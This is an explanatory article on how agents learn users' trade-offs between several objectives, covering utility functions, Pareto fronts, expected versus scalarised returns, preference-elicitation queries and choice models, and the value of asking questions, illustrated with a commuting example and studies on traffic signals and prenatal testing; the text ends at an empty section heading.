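# How agents learn their users' trade-offs between objectives while acting, alone and among other agents

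## Objectives, utility functions and why the trade-off is often unknown

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that can observe its surroundings and act in them, whether a person, a robot or a piece of software. Some software agents act on behalf of a person, who usually cares about several things at once. For example, the person may want a journey to be cheap and quick, or a medical treatment to work and have few side effects. Multi-objective decision making is the study of such choices. An agent can often measure the price and speed of each journey, but it is much less likely to know how much speed the person would give up for a lower price. Without knowing that, it cannot tell which journey is best.

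An objective is one dimension of an outcome on which more is better, such as money or time saved. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. A reward vector lists what an action or policy yields, with one number per objective. The survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) uses commuting as an example. A taxi costs someone riding alone 20 and takes 10 minutes, while a train costs 5 and takes 30 minutes. Negating these numbers so that more is better gives the reward vectors (−20, −10) for the taxi and (−5, −30) for the train. The taxi is faster and the train is cheaper, so the vectors alone do not determine which is the better choice.

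### Turning a vector into one number

A utility function specifies a user's trade-off between objectives by turning a reward vector into a single number that expresses how good the vector is for that user. The simplest kind is linear, which multiplies the reward for each objective by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are never negative and sum to one. The sum can be fixed because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change how the user ranks the options.

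Let the commuter put weight w on cost and 1 − w on time. Then

taxi: −20w − 10(1 − w) = −10 − 10w

train: −5w − 30(1 − w) = −30 + 25w

The taxi is better when −10 − 10w is greater than −30 + 25w, which means 35w < 20, or w < 4/7 (about 0.57). Above 4/7, the train is better. The taxi costs 15 more and saves 20 minutes, so it suits anyone who would pay at least 15 to save that time. An agent choosing between these two options only needs to know whether w is above or below 4/7.

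The 4/7 threshold depends on the units. Measuring time in hours instead of minutes lowers it to 1/46, even though the commuter's preferences haven't changed. This is one reason people struggle to give weights when asked. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes the problem at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, where planners assign orders to couriers and set their pay. Staff discuss priorities in words, but the optimisation software requires numbers, and the effect of a number depends on the scale and unit of each objective.

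A utility function belongs to a user. When several agents act at once, they have a team utility if they all serve one shared utility function, as when they work for the same company. They have individual utilities if each serves its own user's utility function, as when two commuters who could share a taxi value their time differently.

### Preferences that no weights can express

Add two options to the example: a shuttle that costs 14 and takes 22 minutes, and a bus that costs 6 and takes 40.

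| Option | Cost | Minutes | On the Pareto front? | Best for some weight w? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 20 | 10 | Yes | Yes, below 4/7 |
| Shuttle | 14 | 22 | Yes | No |
| Train | 5 | 30 | Yes | Yes, above 4/7 |
| Bus | 6 | 40 | No | No |

The bus is slower and more expensive than the train, so nobody who wants to save time and money would take it. Removing every option that is worse in this way leaves the Pareto front, the set of reward vectors for which no other available vector is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An agent can rule out the bus by assuming only that utility is monotonic, meaning that more of one objective, with the others unchanged, never makes the user worse off.

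Only the shuttle suits a commuter who can spend at most 15 and has to arrive within 25 minutes, yet no value of w makes it the best option. It comes closest at w = 4/7, where it scores −17.4 while the taxi and the train both score −15.7. The commuter's two hard limits make the utility function non-linear, so an agent that assumes a weighted sum will never offer the shuttle, however carefully it estimates the weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) gives a commercial example. A mine owner can send equipment to a site with one mineral, to a site with another, or to a poorer site that has both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it keeps two sets of clients partly satisfied, even if, whatever the prices, one of the single-mineral sites would earn more.

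Which options the agent can safely drop therefore depends on what it knows about the utility function. A coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best one for every utility function the user might have. If the agent knows that the commuter's utility is linear, it needs only the taxi and the train, which form a coverage set for linear utilities, called a convex coverage set. If the utility could be any monotonic function, the agent must also keep the shuttle. Rădulescu (2024) points out in *The World is a Multi-Objective Multi-Agent System* that if a user insists on a minimum for one objective, the agent doesn't need to explore anything below it.

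Much of the literature still assumes linear utility, and there is a serious argument for doing so. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves that with arbitrary monotonic utilities, even finding the outcome with the highest total utility for two people can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. This worst-case result matters little when there are only two or three objectives. The paper also tests the linear assumption on people's choices between outcomes of heart transplant policies. None of the language-model predictors tested was more accurate than the fitted linear functions, even when given the participants' written explanations. Linear utility therefore looks like a fair approximation in that setting, though it would be a poor one for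 the commuter with two hard limits.

### Why nobody fixes the function in advance

If a utility function combines all the objectives into one number, a designer could write it down at the start and give the agent an ordinary single-objective problem. Some researchers think this is always possible. The reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Roijers and colleagues answer that somebody has to specify the function before planning starts, and that often nobody can.

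Sometimes the facts that determine the weights do not exist yet. For example, a transport authority may want short journeys and little pollution, and pay for pollution with credits whose price changes every day. The weight on pollution is then that day's price. Working out a new plan for a complex network every morning may be infeasible, so the authority needs plans prepared in advance for any price.

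In other cases the user has preferences but cannot state them. For example, people may not be able to say how much travel time a fine view is worth if a new railway line would spoil it. Roijers and colleagues concede that this could be estimated from house prices, but they object that weights force people to judge hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing from a list of real alternatives. Setting weights is even harder for a committee whose members disagree. Heart transplantation presents the same difficulty with higher stakes, since an allocation policy has to balance survival after surgery, deaths on the waiting list, geography and fairness.

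Preferences also change. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of military equipment bought over decades by successive governments. A commuter's preferences may differ between Monday and Tuesday because of an important meeting on Tuesday. An agent built around one fixed set of weights needs retraining after such a change and serves the user badly until then. An agent that already has a coverage set can switch policies immediately.

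In practice, engineers often guess the trade-off. They attach rewards and penalties to events, run the agent, and adjust the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this method tries only a few of the possible trade-offs and leaves engineers to make decisions that belong to the user. The size of an adjustment can also be a poor guide to its effect. In the commuting example, raising w from 0.1 to 0.5 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.55 to 0.6 moves every journey from taxi to train. Hayes and colleagues also cite a machine control task in which a clutch had to be engaged quickly and smoothly. One team got acceptable results with a single hand-made reward, but a later study tried several utility functions on the same task and found better policies.

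### Average outcomes and single outcomes

When outcomes vary from one occasion to the next, even fully knowing the utility function does not settle whether the agent should apply it to the average outcome or to each outcome separately.

A commuter works 20 days a month, is always late by train and is never late by taxi. The employer objects only if the commuter is late on more than a quarter of those days, and the commuter's monthly travel budget is 325. Fifteen taxi rides and five train rides cost exactly 325 and meet both limits. If the employer instead fines every late arrival, this mix no longer works, because each of the five train days brings a fine.

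The relaxed case calls for scalarised expected returns (SER), which applies the utility function u to the average outcome over many runs. The strict case calls for expected scalarised returns (ESR), which applies u to each single outcome and then averages. For a policy π,

SER: u( E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π ] )

ESR: E[ u( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ) | π ]

Here rₜ is the reward vector at step t, E is the average over all random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor below one, which makes later rewards count for less. If u is linear, the two criteria are the same, because the weighted sum of averages equals the average of weighted sums.

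SER and ESR can disagree about which option is best when u is non-linear. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) compares two lotteries for a user whose utility is the sum of the squares of the two rewards. The first lottery gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second gives (1, 3) nine times in ten and (10, 2) otherwise. The average outcomes are (3, 3) and (1.9, 2.9), so the first lottery is better under SER, with a utility of 18 against about 12. Under ESR the second is better, with an expected utility of 19.4 against 19. An agent that compared only the averages would discard the second lottery as dominated, and this user would lose the preferred option. Under ESR a coverage set therefore has to take account of the whole distribution of outcomes.

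An agent that takes the taxi with probability 0.6 and the train otherwise spends 14 and travels for 18 minutes on average, which is as cheap as the shuttle and faster. Under SER, the agent can therefore leave out the shuttle, and mixtures like this are why a convex coverage set can also serve users with non-linear utility functions. Under ESR, the mixture fails for a commuter who will spend at most 15 and travel for at most 25 minutes, because every taxi ride is too expensive and every train ride is too slow.

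The best policy depends on what counts as one run, which in the commuting case is a single trip. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) treats a month as one run in a simulated workplace, where a scheduler assigns three employees to three tasks with toxic substances. Optimising for ESR produced a rota that kept everyone's monthly dose near the limit. Optimising for SER protected the two more skilled employees and left the third with the heavy exposure. A third criterion, which applies the utility function to each day's dose before adding up the results, mostly kept people at the tasks that matched their skills. Each criterion had its own learning algorithm and only three training runs, so some of the difference may come from the algorithms. Regardless of these results, a poison can do harm in a day, in a month or over years, so a careful employer has to monitor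 exposure over all three periods.

Non-linear utility can also require the agent to remember the rewards it has already received. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, describe a task in which the agent first receives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random and then chooses one of the same two rewards. The user's utility is the smaller of the two objectives' totals. An agent that keeps track of the first reward chooses the other one and scores 4 every time, while an agent that ignores it chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2. The agent therefore needs to keep observing its rewards after training, which may be hard for a robot trained in a laboratory with sensors that a home lacks.

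### Plan, select, execute

The usual procedure for an unknown utility function has three phases. The agent first plans or learns until it has a coverage set. In the selection phase, either the weights become known and determine the policy, or the user looks through the set and chooses one. Finally, the agent executes that policy. The user never has to judge a hypothetical trade-off, and the heavy computation is finished before anyone is waiting for an answer.

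The procedure assumes that what happens during the first phase doesn't matter to the user. Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*, give ambulances as a counterexample. An ambulance service may want fast responses, low fuel costs and drivers who are not exhausted. It may have to learn how well each deployment strategy meets these objectives while answering real calls, so a poor strategy does damage while it is being tried.

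The standard model of this situation is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms. It does not know their average rewards and learns about an arm only by pulling it. In the multi-objective version, each pull returns a reward vector. User regret measures the total utility lost by not taking the user's best action every time. If μₐ is the average reward vector of arm a and μ* is that of the user's best arm, each pull of arm a adds u(μ*) − u(μₐ) to the regret. This is regret in the SER sense because u applies to average reward vectors.

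For a commuter with w = 0.3, the taxi is worth −13 and the train −22.5, so every train ride adds 9.5 to the regret. If an agent spends 30 mornings on the train to estimate its journey time precisely, so that it can present a complete coverage set, those rides add 285 to the regret before the selection phase begins. If the agent had known early that w was well below 4/7, a few train rides would have been enough.

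The agent thus has to learn about the arms and the user at the same time. These can be separate problems. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026), in which one system serves many users with different weights, gives the example of a hotel, whose location and price stay the same whatever a particular guest thinks of them. The agent finds out what the hotels are like by pulling arms, and it can ask questions to find out about the guest while it is still learning.

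## From a user's answers to a model of utility

In preference elicitation, an agent learns a user's utility function by asking questions, called queries. The agent has to turn each answer into evidence about a function that the user cannot write down.

The most direct method is to ask the user for a score, for example to rate from 0 to 10 a journey that costs 14 and takes 22 minutes. The answer would place the journey on the utility scale, but people are bad at giving such numbers. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, point out that a person's scores drift with mood, which can depend on something as trivial as the weather. A commuter who gives the shuttle a 7 on a sunny Monday and a 5 on a wet Tuesday may value time and money the same on both days. Hayes and colleagues' practical guide describes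 another direct method, in which the user names a target and the agent mixes policies to bring the average reward as close to it as possible. But users who don't yet know what is available may name something unattainable, such as a ten-minute journey for 5.

Relative queries only ask which options are better than which. People find them easier, and their answers stay more consistent over time. Zintgraf and colleagues study four kinds:

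- In a pairwise comparison, the user picks the better of two options, and the winner meets a new option in the next query.
- In a ranking, the user keeps a sorted list and inserts one new option at a time.
- In a clustering, the user picks a single best option and sorts the rest into groups, such as good and bad.
- In a top-rank query, the user ranks the best few options and leaves the others in one group.

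The agent can break all of these down into pairs. A ranking of eight options yields seven pairs of neighbours. A clustering of the same eight into one best, three good and four bad yields 3 + 3 × 4 = 15 pairs, but leaves the options within each group unordered. Zintgraf and colleagues decided against asking how much better one option is than another, because people would again have to give numbers, which they struggle to do.

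### Allowing for mistakes

If the agent treated every answer as certain, a commuter who chose the train over the taxi would rule out every w below 4/7, and a single slip could exclude the true weight for good. Agents therefore use a choice model, which gives the probability of each answer for given utilities. The logistic version is

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)) / s))

If two options are equally good, the user picks each 50% of the time. If x is better by s, the user picks it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 3s, 95% of the time. The scale s therefore measures how large a difference must be before the user's answers become reliable. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper, and the Plackett–Luce model extends it to rankings.

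The probit version starts from an account of how mistakes arise. The user perceives each option's utility with a separate random error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and picks the option that seems better. The difference between two such errors has a variance of 2σ², so

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With suitable scales the two curves are almost the same, and the choice between them is mostly one of mathematical convenience.

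Suppose the agent initially thinks the commuter's weight on cost is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. It asks whether the commuter prefers the taxi or the train, and the commuter chooses the train. The train's utility minus the taxi's is (−30 + 25w) − (−10 − 10w) = 35w − 20. With s = 10, the logistic model gives the probabilities in the third column of this table. Bayes' rule multiplies each by the prior of 0.2 and rescales the results to sum to one.

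| w | 35w − 20 | Probability of choosing the train | Probability of w after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −16.5 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | −9.5 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 11.5 | 0.76 | 0.34 |

The answer raises the probability that w is above 4/7 from 0.40 to 0.61, without ruling out any value of w. The expected value of w rises from 0.50 to about 0.64, which is enough to change the agent's decision from the taxi to the train, because the train now has the higher expected utility.

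The size of this shift depends heavily on s, which the agent usually has to guess or estimate. With s = 1, the same answer would raise the probability that the train is better to 0.96, and with s = 100 only to 0.42. An agent that overestimates its user's consistency will become confident after a few answers, some of which may be mistakes. If it underestimates that consistency, it will learn little from each answer and ask too many questions.

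### Utility functions of any shape

A list of five weights can only describe linear utility, so no such list fits the previous section's commuter, who has two hard limits. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, can model utility without assuming a particular formula. It gives every reward vector an expected utility and a degree of uncertainty, and the user's answers to queries change both.

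The agent has to specify two things beforehand. The prior mean is its guess at each vector's utility before any answers, often simply zero everywhere. The kernel determines how strongly the utilities of two vectors go together. The usual choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2φ)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the vectors. Suppose each objective runs from 0 to 1 and φ is 0.1. Vectors 0.1 apart then have a correlation of 0.95, those 0.5 apart have 0.29, and those a full unit apart have less than 0.01. When the commuter prefers the train to the taxi, the agent therefore also thinks better of a slightly slower train, and learns little about options that resemble neither.

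After each answer, the agent applies Bayes' rule as before, but now to a distribution over utility functions. The probit model and the Gaussian process together give a distribution with no exact formula, so Zintgraf and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable utilities and fits a normal distribution around them. *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025) still models the user with one Gaussian process fitted to pairwise comparisons, and uses others to predict the outcome on each objective.

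More of an objective is better, but a Gaussian process can predict otherwise. In their work on bandits, Roijers and colleagues explain that the process cannot strictly enforce this rule, and that the approximate solutions in the literature don't fit the probit model. They therefore remove dominated options before consulting the utility model, so the agent never proposes the bus, whatever utility the model predicts for it.

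Zintgraf and colleagues build the same knowledge into the model in two ways. They start with a linear prior mean that weights every objective equally, which points the first queries towards promising options. They also give the agent extra data from virtual comparisons, which it can answer without asking the user. For example, one imaginary trip combines the lowest cost among the taxi, the shuttle and the train (5) with the shortest time (10 minutes), and another combines the highest cost (20) with the longest time (30 minutes). Any commuter would prefer the first trip to the shuttle and the shuttle to the second.

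The kernel also assumes that utility changes smoothly. If a commuter can't spend more than 15, their utility drops sharply above that price, and a smooth model will overrate a journey that costs 15.50 until the commuter has turned down something similar. Unlike any weighted sum, the Gaussian process can still learn to favour the shuttle, but it needs answers about journeys both above and below the limit.

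### Simulated users, online participants and traffic experts

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested these methods on simulated users, whose true utility functions they knew. Each user had five objectives and a utility function that summed randomly generated increasing curves, some with several steps and some cubic. The researchers added random errors to the users' answers and averaged the results over 100 runs.

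The linear prior mean and the virtual comparisons both use the fact that more is better, and both helped. The linear prior mean gave the search a fast start, but keeping it throughout eventually led to worse options than having no such prior. The best combination dropped it after five queries and kept the virtual comparisons to the end. Full ranking was generally the best query type and pairwise comparison the worst, both in how quickly they found good options and in how good the final option was. When the answers were very noisy, ranking had no significant lead over clustering and top-rank queries.

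The researchers then recruited 50 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to choose between job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. The participants answered on behalf of a persona, whose preferences the researchers described in simple words so that they had a true utility to measure against. Each participant spent one minute on each of three query types, since the study left out top-rank queries.

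This time all the query types reached similar utility. Participants completed about 15 pairwise comparisons in their minute but only 8 to 10 rankings or clusterings. They most often named ranking as the type they would want in a decision tool, even though more of them felt that the pairwise version captured their preferences. Clustering was the least popular, although the researchers had expected it to be the easiest.

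Several differences could explain why ranking lost its advantage. The jobs had three attributes, while the simulated problems had five objectives, so there was less to learn. The simulation also drew new errors for every item on the list at each step, so a simulated user judged all the old items again whenever a new one arrived. A person who adds one more job to a sorted list probably doesn't do that, and so supplies less new evidence. Either way, the persona limits what the study can show, because participants only had to apply preferences described to them, which is easier than discovering their own.

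The third test used the real preferences of two traffic experts at the city of Amsterdam, who used the system to choose settings for the traffic signals in one of the city's busiest areas. The researchers had simulated two rush hours under 256 settings, ten times each, and recorded 11 objectives covering delays and queue lengths for different directions and kinds of traffic. Removing the dominated settings left 75 candidates. The experts could stop whenever they were satisfied.

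| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Started with | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise comparisons | 22 queries, 4 min 6 s | 20 queries, 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking | 8 queries, 1 min 43 s | 12 queries, 6 min 14 s |

Both experts preferred ranking and needed roughly half as many queries with it as with pairwise comparisons. The times are less informative because each expert took longer with whichever method came first. The experts ended on the same setting with ranking but on different ones with pairwise comparisons, so at least one expert's final choice depended on the form of the question. Nobody knows which setting served the city better, since there was no true utility to check against. Two people are too few to separate the effect of the query type from chance, but the experiment shows that experts can search a space of 11 objectives in a few minutes by answering such queries.

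### Asking about averages or single outcomes

The Amsterdam experts compared averages over ten simulated runs, so their answers showed how they value average traffic, as scalarised expected returns (SER) require. An expert who cared mostly about avoiding the occasional evening of terrible traffic would have needed to see the separate runs.

The right criterion for such an expert is expected scalarised returns (ESR). How often a policy runs doesn't by itself determine which criterion applies. Roijers and colleagues note in their survey that a policy may run many times, each time for a different user, in which case nobody experiences the average. By contrast, *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) suggests that someone who commutes daily may care about the average of many trips.

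The query therefore has to describe the kind of outcome the agent will apply the utility function to. Suppose the agent asks the commuter with two hard limits to choose between a cost of 14 with a time of 18 minutes and a cost of 14 with a time of 22 minutes. The commuter picks the first. But the first option's figures are averages over the mixture of taxi and train rides, in which every trip breaks a limit. The agent should have asked whether the commuter would rather take the shuttle every day or accept a daily draw between taxi and train.

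The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A few train rides a month do no harm to the commuter whose employer tolerates occasional lateness, but questions about single trips would make the train look unacceptable.

The bandit method of Roijers and colleagues uses average reward vectors both to prune options and to query the user. This is consistent, but it restricts the method to SER. Under ESR, the method could delete an option the user prefers, such as the second lottery of Hayes and colleagues, without ever querying the user about it.

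Some researchers have users compare behaviour instead of numbers. Shao, Cohen and colleagues, in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (2023), learn linear weights from comparisons between policies or between sets of trajectories, which are records of particular runs. Trajectories let the user see the variation that an average hides. But they take longer to read, and a user judging a set of them must weigh probabilities as well as objectives.

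### Whether there is a stable function to learn

Psychologists have good evidence against the assumption, made so far in this section, that each answer is a noisy reading of a utility function that already exists in the user's mind. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over a bet with a low chance of a large one, yet put a higher price on the second bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to show that poor incentives or confusion explained these preference reversals, but found that the reversals persisted.

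In a 1988 experiment by Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic, most people who chose between two road safety programmes took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost. Others had to fill in a missing cost so that the two programmes would be equally attractive, and nearly all gave figures that implied a preference for the cheaper one. The two groups' answers gave very different weights for lives and money, although both questions should have revealed the same ones. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, and that the form of the question helps to shape it.

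Reversals matter for choice models because the models treat inconsistency as random error. Random errors cancel out over many answers, which is why Zintgraf and colleagues keep contradictory comparisons in the data. But reversals are systematic. If pairwise choices push people towards the objective that seems most important, a hundred more will push them the same way, and the agent will become more certain of a weight that a different question would not have produced. Comparisons may still be the best available query, particularly when the agent will make the same kind of choices for the user. But the agent should be cautious about using the result for a different purpose, such as setting a price.

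Real changes of mind cause a different problem, because the Bayesian update above treats all answers as evidence about one fixed w. If a commuter takes a taxi to an important meeting after months of choosing the train, the choice looks like a mistake. If the agent knows about the meeting, it can make the weight depend on the occasion. Otherwise it can assume some probability that the weight changes from day to day. Suppose the commuter's w has a 10% chance each day of being redrawn from the original five values. Ten days after the single answer above, the probability that w exceeds 4/7 has fallen from 0.61 to 0.47. Such an agent adapts faster but has to ask again, and the next section covers when it should.

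### When the user cannot choose

All the models so far assume that, given any two options, a user either prefers one or finds them equally good, which economists call completeness. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of modern utility theory, already doubted this assumption. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) builds a choice model without it. In this model, the user can answer that the first option is better, that the second is better, that the two are equally good, or that they are incomparable.

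The last two answers are easy to confuse. If the commuter finds the taxi and the train equally good, lowering the taxi fare from 20 to 19 should make them choose the taxi. If they can't decide because one is much cheaper and the other much faster, that discount won't help them choose.

Behavioural research gives some support for treating the two separately. Drago and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Tversky and Eldar Shafir, who found that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict more. They also cite Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that people who could defer a choice were more consistent than those who had to choose. Preference-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns rewards from people's comparisons of its behaviour, usually discards such non-answers, which loses evidence about where the objectives conflict.

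In the model, each option has a utility for every objective, and the user's answer depends on δ, the vector of differences between the two options' utilities. The most likely answer must be "first" if the first option is far better on every objective, and "second" if the second option is. It must be "equally good" if all the differences are zero, and "incomparable" if each option is far better on some objective. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the user's actual answer. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets these requirements has a convex loss. Convexity matters because every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so a program that keeps reducing the loss ends up at the best fit.

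One way to see why is to look at pairs of options where the first is better by x on cost and worse by x on time, with x ranging from very negative to very positive. Suppose the loss for every answer were convex.

1. At both ends "incomparable" is the likeliest of four answers, so its probability cannot fall towards zero and its loss stays bounded. A convex curve that stays bounded in both directions is flat. The probability of "incomparable" is therefore the same number c all along the line.
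2. In the middle, at x = 0, "equally good" must be likelier than c, so c is less than 1/2. Far out it must be less likely than c. A convex loss that has started to rise keeps rising, so the probability of "equally good" falls to zero at both ends.
3. At the ends, "first" and "second" then share the remaining 1 − c, which is more than 1/2. Neither can exceed c, so both keep a positive probability. By the argument in step 1, their probabilities are also constant along the line.
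4. In the middle the other three answers therefore still take up all the probability, and nothing remains for "equally good", which has to be the likeliest answer there.

Drago and colleagues' model gives each answer a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The scores for "first" and "second" are plus and minus half the sum of the differences δ, and "equally good" has a constant score α. The score for "incomparable" is γ√d · std(δ) + β, where d is the number of objectives and std(δ) is the standard deviation of the differences, which is large when they have opposite signs. In the commuter example, with costs and minutes measured in tens and α = 0.1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the differences for taxi against train are (−1.5, 2). "Incomparable" then has a probability of 0.52, against 0.19 for the taxi and 0.12 for the train. For train against bus, the differences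 are (0.1, 1), and the most likely answer is the train, at 0.36.

Without convexity, the fitting program may stop at a local optimum. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error, but part of the bound is proportional to how often the user answers "incomparable" and does not shrink with more data. They give a procedure that still finds the best fit for two objectives, but leave the problem open for three.

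Even when the model fits a user's answers perfectly, they don't fully determine the user's objectives. With two objectives, the answers determine each option's utilities up to swapping the two objectives and rescaling the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives explain the same answers equally well. An agent that hears "incomparable" about the taxi and the train also still has to get the commuter to work. The answer implies that neither option is clearly wrong, but the agent needs some other reason to pick one. Drago and colleagues illustrate their theory only in a small simulated grid world, so it is unknown whether people would use the fourth answer as the model assumes.

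### Comparisons under given weights and from several teachers

In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) remove the conflict by telling the person who answers, the "teacher", which weights to use. The teacher sees two stretches of behaviour and a weight vector w, and says which stretch is better under w or that neither is. A neural network learns a reward vector r̂ for each situation and action. It is trained so that the logistic model predicts the teacher's answers from the sums of r̂ over each stretch, weighted by w. The agent then trains one policy that takes w as an input, so it doesn't need retraining when priorities change.

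The method makes strong assumptions about the teacher, who must be able to answer for any pair and any weights, always give the same answer, and have transitive preferences (preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C). Under these conditions, Mu and colleagues prove that comparisons across all weights recover every policy on a convex Pareto front. They also prove that asking about each objective separately is enough for a front of any shape.

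Their experiments compared the method with an "oracle", the same learning algorithm with access to the true rewards. On three standard test problems, the method came close to the oracle in average utility, though in one of them, a resource-gathering game, it covered the range of trade-offs less well. In simulated energy storage and motorway driving, it achieved higher average utility than the oracle. A program computed the answer to every comparison from the true rewards, so the comparisons contained no information that the oracle lacked. Mu and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards made training more stable.

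No people took part, perhaps because the method needs so many answers. Each round required 3,000, covering 300 pairs under each of 10 weight vectors. At the pace of the online participants in the job study, one round would take more than three hours. Drago and colleagues object more fundamentally that the given weights supply exactly the information that comparisons alone cannot reveal. A commuter who can't say what weight they put on cost may find it no easier to judge journeys as if that weight were 0.37. The method learns what the objectives are, but not how a particular user trades them off.

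It also assumes a single teacher. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when several teachers disagree. In one simulation, one teacher wants a running robot to go fast and another wants it to save energy. LEMUR fits a separate reward model to each teacher's answers and trains a set of policies that weigh the teachers' preferences differently. Each teacher can then pick the policy that suits them best.

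Across four simulated tasks, an agent that pooled all the answers into one reward model made no real progress, and neither did one that averaged the separately learned rewards. Mu and colleagues' method, which also pools the answers, did better than these two but generally worse than LEMUR. The scoring explains part of LEMUR's lead over the first two. Adikari and colleagues credited each teacher with the policy in the set that suited that teacher best, and an agent with only one policy can hardly satisfy two teachers who want opposite things. The comparison with Mu and colleagues' method is fairer because both methods had six policies, and LEMUR's advantage is smaller there. On hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible outcomes the policies cover, LEMUR was clearly ahead on one task and about level on the other three.

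LEMUR normally used 3,900 answers per teacher, but it learned adequate policies for the running robot from 260. Two members of Adikari's team also served as human teachers, comparing short videos of the robot. One favoured speed and the other calm movement, and each gave 200 answers in under half an hour. Training on one teacher's answers alone produced long, bounding strides, and training on the other's produced a low crouch, while LEMUR found a gait in between. The trial shows that a person can manage this number of questions. Because the teachers knew the method and had written instructions about what to prefer, it does not test whether the method works for people who are still deciding what they want.

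## Deciding when to ask and when to act

Every question takes some of the user's time, and the answer is useful only if it might change what the agent does. An agent that learns while acting therefore has to weigh the expected benefit of an answer against the time the user would spend giving it.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the agent knows how much the taxi and the train cost and how long they take, but thinks the commuter's weight on cost, w, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. On average the taxi then scores −15 and the train −17.5, so an agent that doesn't ask should take the taxi. This is a mistake whenever w is above 4/7, where the train is better by 35w − 20. Averaged over all values of w, the mistake costs

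∫ (35w − 20) dw from w = 4/7 to w = 1, which is about 3.2 per trip.

This amount is the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something first. If the commuter always answers correctly, the question "taxi or train?" is worth 3.2. For a single trip, the agent should ask only if the burden of asking is less than that. If the answer will guide 20 trips, the question is worth about 64.

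A less reliable answer is worth less. With the logistic choice model from the previous section and s = 10, one answer is worth about 1.1 per trip. The value also depends on the question. A question that reveals only whether w is above 0.9 is worth 1.3 even if the answer is always right, because most commuters who should take the train have a w below 0.9.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, applied this idea to pregnant women deciding whether to have a prenatal test. The tests detect chromosomal conditions such as Down's syndrome but increase the risk of miscarriage, and women weigh these outcomes very differently. The method starts from a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from earlier patients, and then repeats four steps:

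1. Find the strategy with the highest expected utility under the current distribution.
2. Draw many utility functions from the distribution, and work out how much worse this strategy is, on average, than the best strategy for each.
3. If this expected loss is below a threshold, stop and recommend the strategy.
4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information and update the distribution.

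Each question is a standard gamble, in which the patient chooses between getting one outcome for sure and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. The lottery can have any probability of winning, so there are infinitely many possible questions. But Chajewska and colleagues prove that, if the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable question always lies at a point where two strategies tie. In the commuting example, the tie is at w = 4/7.

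The researchers tested the method on a model with 108 outcomes, using the utility functions of 51 women from an earlier study. They used four fifths of the functions to estimate the distribution and the rest to answer the method's questions. With the looser of two thresholds, the method asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and had an average loss of 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale where the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. With the stricter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions and had an average loss of 0.001 to 0.015. Because the answers came from recorded utilities, the test did not include mistakes that patients might make when answering. The stopping rule controls only the average loss, and the worst-case loss under the looser threshold was 0.28.

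### Questions that pay only in combination

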